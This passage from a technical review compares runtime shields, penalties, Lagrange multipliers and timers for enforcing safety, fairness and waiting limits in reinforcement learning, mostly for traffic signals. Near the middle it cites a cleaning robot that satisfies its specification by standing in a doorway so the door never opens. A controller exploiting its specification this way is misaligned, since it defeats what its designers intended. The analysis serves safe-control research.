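The remedy is to replace "eventually" with a numeric bound, "within b steps". This makes the property a safety property, so the classical method applies again. Bloem and colleagues did this for the liveness parts of ten common specification patterns.

*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) extended shields to systems that run in continuous time. It models them as timed automata, which have clocks that return to zero at chosen events. One example is a light switch that must stay on for between 1 and 5 time units and, while off, must blink at least once every 3. A timed pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe outputs, like an action mask. A timed post-shield checks the controller's output and replaces it if necessary. The post-shield can guarantee that it will return control to the controller within a set time.

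Continuous time adds a difficulty because the shield cannot determine, at the last moment when an action can still meet the deadline, whether the controller was about to act. Bloem and colleagues therefore let the shield take over with a "last-chance" action whenever any further delay would leave the winning region. They tested post-shields on reinforcement learning for a platoon of cars, both during and after learning.

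### Shields for eventual service

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields, which enforce liveness properties by nudging the policy more and more strongly. A strategy template marks some actions as forbidden, some as allowed only a finite number of times, and some as "live", meaning the agent must keep taking them if it keeps reaching the states where they are available. At the two-road junction, starting a service would be a live action.

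For each group of live actions, the shield counts how often the agent has had the opportunity and passed it up. If the count is n and the policy gives a live action probability μ, the shield raises this to

μ + γn

and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The enforcement parameter γ sets how fast the pressure builds. The shield also sets any probability at or below a cut-off θ to zero, so that the alternatives to the live action eventually disappear. When the agent takes the live action, the count returns to zero. To compute the template, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

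The next table applies this rule at the two-road junction, with θ = 0.001, to an agent that would never choose to serve the side road.

| γ | Mean wait (slots) | Cars that wait over 20 slots | Throughput | Longest wait possible (slots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 | 24% | 1.69 | About 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 43 | 86% | 1.88 | About 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 129 | 99% | 1.96 | About 10 million |

All three settings satisfy the liveness property. Waits near those in the last column are extremely unlikely, but the formal guarantee rules out only longer ones. A designer can enforce a limit by choosing the two parameters. With θ at 0.45 and γ at 0.072, every wait falls between 15 and 20 slots. The shield then acts as a slightly random timer, and the designer had to start from the 20-slot limit to find those values.

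Anand and colleagues prove that, if the agent can always get from any state to any other, a small enough γ keeps the average reward as close to the unshielded optimum as the designer likes. This is possible because the waits double, so service becomes rare and barely lowers the average reward.

Their main experiment had a robot collect rewards in 383 randomly generated grids while repeatedly returning to a target region. The learned policy ignored the target. Over 100,000 steps per grid, they compared the shield with simply making the policy more random, so that the robot sometimes reached the target by accident. At similar average rewards, the shielded robot visited the target much more often than the randomized one, whose visits were always rare. Raising γ increased the visits but lowered the reward, most steeply where the target was far from the rewards. In a second test, a policy had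 learned only to land a simulated lunar lander safely, and the shield guided the lander onto its pad. The grid results measure how often the robot visited the target, not the longest gap between visits.

### Adaptive shields for traffic lights

The shield in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) has no hard property to enforce. It sits between a traffic-light controller and the junction, and minimises the long-run average of

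γ · (performance cost) + (1 − γ) · (interference cost)

The performance cost is the difference between the longest north–south queue and the longest east–west queue. The shield also incurs a fixed interference cost, c₂, each time it changes the controller's command. The designer again chooses γ between 0 and 1, but here it weighs the two costs against each other. The shield takes four queue lengths and the current command as input, estimates from recent traffic how the queues will change, and recomputes its strategy every 500 seconds.

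Pranger and colleagues first simulated one junction, where the controller gave each direction 20 seconds in turn. After 500 seconds, one road's share of the arriving cars rose to 65%. They tried interference costs of 5, 7 and 9, and all three shields cut total waiting by orders of magnitude. The shields with higher costs began to intervene later, but all three ended up at the same level. In part of Helsinki's road network, they shielded six junctions and blocked a section of highway for 5,000 seconds, which sent its traffic through side streets. Waiting again fell by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded lights. In a third test, the shield gave priority to buses, which then waited less, but general waiting times rose.

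These gains were measured against controllers that could not respond to the change in traffic. The study does not include a comparison with a simple rule such as max-pressure, which would also have shifted green time towards the longer queues. It also does not test a learned controller or report the longest time any driver waited.

This performance cost, like the queue-variance penalty, would not protect the side car at the two-road junction. The difference between the queues is 1 whatever the light does, so the best shield never interferes.

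If the performance cost is instead the side car's elapsed wait, with γ at 0.5, the best wait is √(2c₂) slots. An interference cost of 200 gives 20 slots, and a cost of 50 gives 10. The designer again has to tune a weight and finds out afterwards which limit it produces. But unlike a penalty in the reward, this weight does not need retuning when main-road traffic doubles, because the formula does not count the main-road cars turned away to serve the side car.

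In 2019, Guy Avni and colleagues proposed an earlier version of the shield that treated the controller as an adversary. Computing it means solving a game between the shield and the worst possible controller, with random traffic. Pranger and colleagues model the controller as random, so only the shield's strategy has to be computed. The table compares computing times at one junction, with the same maximum queue length in the model for every road.

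| Longest queue in the model | Controller as adversary (seconds) | Controller as random (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 632 | 0.16 |
| 10 | Over 900 | 0.22 |
| 30 | – | 15.5 |

Performance was the same with both models. The faster version relies on an estimate of the controller's behavior, which can be wrong if that behavior suddenly changes.

### Equal treatment of groups

Some shields enforce fairness between groups of people. In *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024), a trained classifier accepts or rejects applicants one at a time, and the shield can reverse any decision but incurs a penalty for doing so. After a fixed number of decisions, the shield must have kept the gap between two groups within a limit κ. The gap is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, calculated over all applicants for demographic parity and over only qualified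 applicants for equal opportunity.

The program again works backwards. After the last decision, the remaining cost is zero if the gap is within κ and infinite otherwise. Before each earlier decision, the shield compares the expected costs of following the classifier and reversing it, and takes the option with the lower cost. An option that could make the limit impossible to meet has infinite cost, so the shield never takes it. The gap depends only on a few counts, such as how many people from each group have applied and how many the shield has accepted, so the program does not need to consider every history separately.

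The fairness limit therefore holds in every run, whereas most methods guarantee fairness only on average. The shield needs an estimate of who will apply and what the classifier will recommend. If the estimate is inaccurate, the limit still holds, but the shield reverses more decisions than necessary.

Cano and colleagues tested this on four standard datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, using runs of 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. Without a shield, the classifiers broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but they never broke it with one. Computing a shield took about 1 second and 30 megabytes of memory for demographic parity, and 1.5 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes for equal opportunity.

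At a limit of 0.1, the loss of accuracy was below 9% for demographic parity on every dataset, but between 52% and 54% for equal opportunity on the German credit data with gender as the protected attribute. The paper describes the loss as small in most cases, which is true of demographic parity but obscures the large losses for equal opportunity on the German credit data.

Fairness in each period does not guarantee fairness overall. Suppose 1 person from group A and 49 from group B apply in the first period, and the shield rejects them all. In the second period, 49 from A and 1 from B apply, and the shield accepts them all. It treats the groups equally in each period, but the overall acceptance rate is 98% for A and 2% for B. Shields that take earlier periods into account can avoid this if neither group is too rare. In tests over ten periods, such a shield met the fairness limit in every run,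 but the program had to recompute it at the start of each period.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, intervene at random instead. Take a platform that shows one of two companies' advertisements to each visitor, and let x be the first company's share so far. If the target is 0.5, the shield might reverse a decision that would push x further away with probability

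4(x − 0.5)²

This is 4% when x is 0.6 and 16% when x is 0.7. The designer sets a wide range for the share at any time after an initial period, and a narrow range for its long-run value. The share stays in the wide range with high probability and converges to a point in the narrow range with probability 1. These guarantees assume that the decision maker favours each company at a fixed, known rate. If the rate is fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate it and still reach the long-run target. If the rate changes, a strong enough shield can only keep the long-run share within a range.

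The short-term bound is loose. With a long-run share of 0.5 and an allowed range of 0.4 to 0.6, the bound on the chance of being outside the range drops to 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. Cano and colleagues therefore calculate this chance exactly for the early decisions, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of those decisions.

The table compares the method with two of the earlier shields on the income, reoffending and credit data. It shows averages over 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method, with 500 applicants in each.

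| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Gap at the end | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Same fairness shield in every period | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Fairness shield recomputed each period | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

All three had a limit of 0.15. The energy shield also had a long-run target of 0.075, so part of its smaller gap comes from that stricter goal. The recomputed shield met both figures on average with about a quarter of the interventions.

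Treating groups equally is a different goal from limiting each wait. As with Nash welfare, equal totals do not show when each car is served, and averages over a long history allow very long gaps. After 10,000 decisions split equally between two roads, 2,500 in a row can go to one road before its share leaves the range of 0.4 to 0.6. The target permits such a run, although the energy shield would probably interrupt it.

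These fairness shields also assume that one decision settles each case, as when an applicant is rejected and counted once. This assumption does not hold at a traffic signal, where a driver who does not get a green light is still waiting in the next time slot.

### Wrong models, too many states and unexpected arrivals

A shield that interferes as little as possible leaves no margin for error. At the two-road junction, it acts only once a car has waited 18 slots, so if the yellow lasts one slot longer than the model assumes, every car that depends on the shield waits 21 slots. Designing for a limit of 19 slots would absorb that error and reduce throughput by only about 0.01 cars per slot. If the detector reports each car two slots late, the shield has to act when the recorded wait is 16 slots. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends safety shields to such delayed observations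 and tests them in a driving simulator.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of side roads. If each road is either empty or has a front car that has waited between 0 and 20 slots, there are 22 possibilities per road. Five roads have about 5 million combinations and nine have about 1.2 trillion, even if the model ignores the cars behind the front one. Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, so five roads are manageable, but nine would probably need a coarser model.

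The 2015 tool reached its limits much sooner. After an error, it tracks the set of states the controller might have intended to reach, so that it can correct as little as possible, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially. For a pattern in which a response must follow a request before some third event, Bloem and colleagues report computation times of 5.4 seconds with a deadline of 12 steps, 38 seconds with 14 and 377 seconds with 16. A simpler pattern with a deadline of 256 steps took 33 seconds. An action mask avoids this extra work because it needs only the winning region, not the controller's intended state.

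Pranger and colleagues began with a coarse model that counted queues only up to three cars, so the shield treated a queue of 15 like a queue of 3. At the higher interference costs, the shield intervened little until several updates had raised that maximum.

Unexpected arrivals can make a property impossible to guarantee. Suppose the designer adds a 20-slot waiting limit to the three properties of the highway and farm road. In the model, emergency vehicles can arrive without a break and keep both lights red forever. No strategy meets the limit, so the program reports that no shield exists. Large groups of cars cause the same problem. If 30 cars arrive together on a side road and one passes per slot of green, the last waits at least 31 slots.

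The designer must therefore assume some limit on what arrives, and a cautious assumption lowers throughput even when the event it guards against never happens. Suppose an ambulance may hold all the lights at the two-road junction on red for up to four slots, at most once during any car's wait. The shield must then start a service at 14 slots instead of 18 unless an ambulance has already come. With no ambulances, each car waits 16 slots and throughput is 1.69 cars per slot instead of 1.75. If two ambulances come during one wait, a car can still exceed the waiting-time limit.

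How a shield behaves after an assumption fails depends on how the designer wrote the property. Designers usually write it as "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", which is true whenever an assumption is false. Krishna and colleagues point out that a strategy computed from this form may drop all its guarantees as soon as one assumption fails, or may even cause the failure. In their example, a cleaning robot must visit every room provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can satisfy this property by standing in a doorway so that the door never opens.

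Their alternative prepares a separate strategy for every subset of the assumptions, estimates during operation which ones still hold, and shifts towards the matching strategy. In their tests it settled within a few hundred steps. But ten assumptions require 1,024 strategies, and the method guarantees only that something eventually happens, which sets no limit on waiting time. For a junction, a simpler precaution is to specify what the light does outside the winning region, such as serving whoever has waited longest until all waits are back within the limit.

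## Experiments that compare several methods on the same task

A shield's guarantee follows from its model, but choosing between a shield, a timer, a penalty and a multiplier requires experiments, because how well agents learn and how much throughput they lose may depend on the method. Few studies have tried two or more of these methods on the same system, and most of those count crashes, hard braking or rule violations instead of long waits.

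### One safety rule in three places

Du, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *SafeLight*, built the same safety rule into a traffic-light controller in several ways. The rule concerns left turns. On a permitted left turn, drivers wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic, while on a protected one the oncoming traffic has a red light. Following US signal-timing guidelines, the rule marks a permitted turn as unsafe under certain conditions, for example when oncoming cars drive faster than 45 miles per hour. Three of the versions were:

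- An override, which turns the left-turn light red if the agent has chosen an unsafe permitted turn.
- An extra term in the loss, the error that the neural network learns to reduce. The term grows as the agent's preferences among actions move away from the safe choice.
- A penalty in the reward, which depends on the same distance from the safe choice.

Du and colleagues made some simulated drivers ignore cars already in the junction so that there were enough crashes to compare. The table gives averages over ten runs with one learning algorithm.

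| Controller | Average delay | Crashes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety rule | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| Rule as an override | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| Rule in the loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| Rule as a reward penalty | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary weighted sum of traffic and safety rewards | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Fixed timetable | 27.38 | 7.0 |

The override and the reward penalty did about equally well, since 0.2 crashes per run is only two crashes in ten runs. With a different learning algorithm, the penalty cut crashes by 99% at an invented junction, while the override cut them by 94%. At a junction modelled on one in Cologne, the override had the best balance of crashes and delay.

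The override did not prevent some crashes because its rule did not cover them. In one case, a car entered the junction on yellow and was still there when the light turned red, so it conflicted with the opposing traffic. The agent with the reward penalty avoided some crashes that occurred under the override.

A safety override can also make drivers wait. The one in this study keeps permitted left turns on red while the oncoming traffic has no gaps, so drivers have to wait for the next protected phase. That phase always comes if the phases have a fixed order, but in some tests the agent chose phases freely and could in principle have left those drivers waiting indefinitely. The study reports average waits, which could look acceptable even if one turning lane was never served.

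### Multipliers against masks and fixed penalties

In *Multimodal Traffic Signal Control via Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Nousch and colleagues (2024) compared a Lagrange multiplier with an action mask at a junction used by trams, buses and cars. They constrained emergency braking, counting an incident whenever a change to yellow made a vehicle within 40 metres of the stop line brake as hard as it could. Over ten simulated hours, with a new random traffic pattern every six minutes, there were 48 incidents with the multiplier and 76 with the mask.

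In a separate test, the multiplier controller had the shortest queues and public-transport delays in light and medium traffic, but both fluctuated widely in heavy traffic. Zhou and colleagues do not report the longest waits or the number of training seeds.

This is weak evidence against masks, because the study does not list the rules its mask enforced. A mask that forbade any change while a vehicle was within 40 metres would have prevented all the incidents. In heavy traffic, however, a vehicle would almost always be that close, so the light might never change and vehicles on the other roads would be left waiting.

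Satheesh and Powell compared their learned multiplier with a fixed penalty weight of 0.2 for breaking the same limits on green times and skipped turns. Their controller extends MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. It had 14% less average delay than MAPPO with the fixed penalty, but only 3% less than IPPO, in which each junction learns separately. MAPPO had a learning rate ten times higher than the other two, so the multiplier may account for little of the 14%. With all three limits in force, IPPO had slightly better throughput and delay, but broke the limits more often.

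The multiplier in that study also could not settle. The designers set the allowed share of violations to zero, and a share cannot be negative, so the multiplier could only rise, except through errors in the predicted cost. In effect, the experiment compared a fixed penalty with a growing one. The study reports the share of lights in violation but not the waiting times.

### When a requirement becomes impossible to meet

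The clearest comparison of service gaps comes from wireless scheduling. *On the Robustness of Age for Learning-Based Wireless Scheduling in Unknown Environments* (Steiger and Li, 2026) studies a controller that learns the quality of each link while choosing which node transmits. Each node has a virtual queue of delivery requests, which arrive at the rate the node needs and leave when it transmits successfully. One policy gives priority to the node with the longest virtual queue, whose length acts as a Lagrange multiplier. Another gives priority to the node whose oldest request has waited longest.

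In stable conditions, with six nodes and 1,000 simulation runs, the two policies performed about equally well. Steiger and Li then simulated two nodes that needed 0.8 and 0.1 successful transmissions per slot. Both links started with a success rate of 0.9. For half the run, the first link's rate dropped to 0.5, which made its requirement impossible to meet.

The queue-length policy then neglected the second node, even though that node's link still worked well. The first node's virtual queue grows by 0.3 per slot even if it always transmits, while the second node's grows by only 0.1 if it never transmits. A neglected node's oldest request ages by one slot in every slot, so the age-based policy eventually serves that node. At these rates, that policy gives each node about 58% of what it needs.

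Steiger and Li report that the queue-length policy never recovered after the link improved. Judging by the stated rates, the simulation probably ended too soon to show a recovery. The gap between the two virtual queues takes half of the run to close, as long as it took to build up, but only a third of the run remained. Even in a longer run, the second node would go without service for twice as long as the disturbance lasted.

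Steiger and Li also tried ranking nodes by the time since their last success. This kept the gaps short but missed the throughput requirements. Adding that time to the queue length did not help enough, because the queue length came to dominate the sum.

### Benchmarks with simulated robots

General benchmarks compare more methods, but on robots instead of queues. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained five kinds of constrained agent on six tasks with five seeds each. One uses a safety layer, which changes each proposed action to the nearest one it predicts to be safe. Another uses a recovery policy, which takes over when the estimated risk is too high. Two others use a single multiplier and a network that gives each state its own multiplier, respectively. The fifth, the study's own method, combines a fixed penalty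 during training with corrections to each action.

The table shows the percentage of time steps with a violation after training, for five of the tasks.

| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | Recovery policy | Single multiplier | Multiplier network | Penalty and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
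| Flying along a circle | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Driving | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The multiplier network had fewer violations than the safety layer on every task, but the single multiplier did worst of the constrained agents on the speed limit. On the cube task, the safety layer and the single multiplier have identical results, including the margin of error, which may be a copying mistake.

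Both multiplier methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. Zhang and colleagues set it 30 times lower than the policy's and found that raising it could sharply worsen performance, especially for the multiplier network. They advise keeping it far below the policy's learning rate, which is the opposite of the default settings Baelde found in three common code bases.

They also set the allowed cost of a whole episode to zero, which is like requiring that no car ever exceed the waiting limit. With this limit, two multiplier methods and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) failed to improve their policies on the pole task and still incurred costs.

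Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, extended the comparison to eight types of robot, including drones, arms and walking machines. They built all the constrained agents on the same learning algorithm and aimed for zero violations. They found that multiplier-based methods were the safest overall, though they sometimes gave up a lot of reward. CPO and a variant kept more of the reward but were less safe on complex robots. Methods that correct each action worked well on simple robots but poorly on complex ones.

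That ranking did not hold on robot arms, where the multiplier methods struggled to learn the task and the correcting methods did well on both reward and safety. According to an earlier passage in the same paper, the correcting methods also reduced cost more than the others did, which contradicts the overall ranking.

The safest method in a benchmark can still exceed the limit. In *GUARD*, the multiplier methods rarely reached zero violations. In the newer and larger comparison by Spoor and colleagues, neither multiplier updates nor the best fixed weights kept every task within its limit. That comparison did not include overrides, so it does not show how overrides rank against multipliers.

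### Why a learned safety layer differs from a timer

The safety layer's poor results do not count against timers or shields with a known model, because the layer has to learn its model from data. It predicts the next cost as

c + g(s) · a

where c is the previous cost, a is the action, and g(s) is the learned effect of the action in state s. This straight-line approximation works for simple robots, but Zhao and colleagues found that it fails on a four-legged one, whose movements are far from linear. Zhang and colleagues add that correcting a single step ignores risks further ahead.

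At the two-road junction, the layer would fail to enforce the 20-slot limit even with perfect predictions, because it looks only one slot ahead. When the side car has waited 18 or 19 slots, another slot of main-road green does not yet break the limit, so the layer would allow it. The layer would start serving the car only at 20 slots, and the car would pass in slot 22. A timer's threshold already allows for the service time, and its clock does not have to be learned.

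A recovery policy accounts for risks further ahead, but it relies on a learned estimate of those risks. The benchmark results are therefore more relevant to overrides that depend on predicted quantities, such as the length of a language-model request or the time a queue will take to clear.

### Combining a soft method with an override

In the 2022 comparison, the method that combined a penalty with corrections had the fewest violations on four of the five tasks in the table. On the speed-limit task, Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty and the corrections separately. The agent broke the limit in 5.1% of steps with only the penalty, 38.9% with only the corrections, and 0.6% with both. The penalty teaches the agent to propose actions that are nearly safe, so the corrections can be small. Each decision takes about five times as long, which still allows 400 decisions per second.

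The same method was only moderately safe in *GUARD*. Zhao and colleagues describe only its correction step, so they may have tested it without the penalty that made it effective. They also used a different underlying learning algorithm.

At the two-road junction, a timer can remove a multiplier's worst weakness, the very long waits of some cars, without reducing throughput. With 100-slot epochs and a target of one side car per 20 slots, the multiplier alone let some cars wait 603 slots. Adding a timer that forces a service whenever a car has waited 38 slots keeps every wait to at most 40. The multiplier still brings the mean wait to 20 slots, with 46% of side cars waiting 40 slots and 54% waiting three. Throughput stays at 1.75 cars per slot.

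The timer's limit has to be looser than the multiplier's target. If the timer limits every wait to 20 slots, the forced services alone meet the target. The multiplier then falls to zero, and the agent serves only when the timer forces it to.

Frequent overrides by a timer can also show that a fixed penalty weight no longer suits the traffic. With the squared-wait penalty at a weight of 0.0125, the agent serves the side road every 20 slots, so a timer that limits waits to 25 slots never overrides it. If main-road traffic doubles and the agent retrains with the same weight, it would wait 30 slots without the timer, so the timer has to force every service.

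Penalizing each forced service, as Islam and Li do for their safety override, would remove this warning, because the agent would learn to act just before the timer ran out.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* uses a simpler combination of a penalty and fixed rules. The waiting penalty, with a weight of 0.3, influences how long each green lasts, but the agent cannot change the order of phases or make a green shorter than 15 seconds.

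### The missing comparison on waiting limits

No published experiment in traffic signals, job scheduling, request serving or wireless networks appears to apply a penalty, a fair-welfare objective, a multiplier and a timer to the same waiting limit and report the longest waits. Two studies of language-model servers, the quota study by Zhang and colleagues and *Ranking Before Serving*, report long waits with and without promotion rules, but neither trains an agent with a waiting penalty or a multiplier.

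*Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for moving traffic-light controllers from simulation to real roads, could be used to compare these methods. It measures fairness by the spread in the number of vehicles served from each approach to the intersection. In one test, two reward designs led to almost the same total, 1,375 and 1,374 vehicles served per episode, but the spread was 681 vehicles under the first and zero under the second. The experiment would also have to record individual waits, which the spread doesn't measure.

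A fair comparison would use one simulator, one learning algorithm and one limit, such as 120 seconds for every vehicle. All the agents would observe elapsed waits, and every method would get the same number of training runs for tuning. The candidates could be:

- a throughput reward alone, as the baseline
- a squared-wait penalty
- an alpha-fair objective for the roads' service rates
- a multiplier on the time since each road's last service
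- a throughput reward with a timer
- a multiplier with a looser timer behind it
- max-pressure with the same timer and no learning.

The last candidate would show whether learning still adds anything once a timer enforces the limit.

After training each controller on one traffic pattern, the experimenters would double the main-road traffic, then make a side road busier, and then briefly exceed the junction's capacity. The overload matters because starvation may not appear below capacity, and it did not appear in the test at 99% load in *Beyond Prediction*. Traffic should then fall low enough for the controller to clear the backlog, unlike in Steiger and Li's test.

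The experimenters should test each agent on the new traffic both with learning switched off and after retraining. Suppose main-road traffic doubles at the two-road junction. With learning off, an agent that observes only the light and the elapsed wait would still serve the side road every 20 slots, so the methods would look equally robust. After retraining, the wait would rise under the squared-wait penalty and the alpha-fair objective but not under the multiplier or the timer.

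For each road and training seed, the results should include throughput, the number of vehicles that waited longer than the limit, and the mean, 99th-percentile and longest waits, counting vehicles still in the queue at the end. The number of forced services would show how much each controller relies on the timer, and the time it takes to recover from the overload would show how long drivers are affected. Each test would need about 3,000 cars on every side road to have a good chance of detecting violations that affect one car in 1,000.
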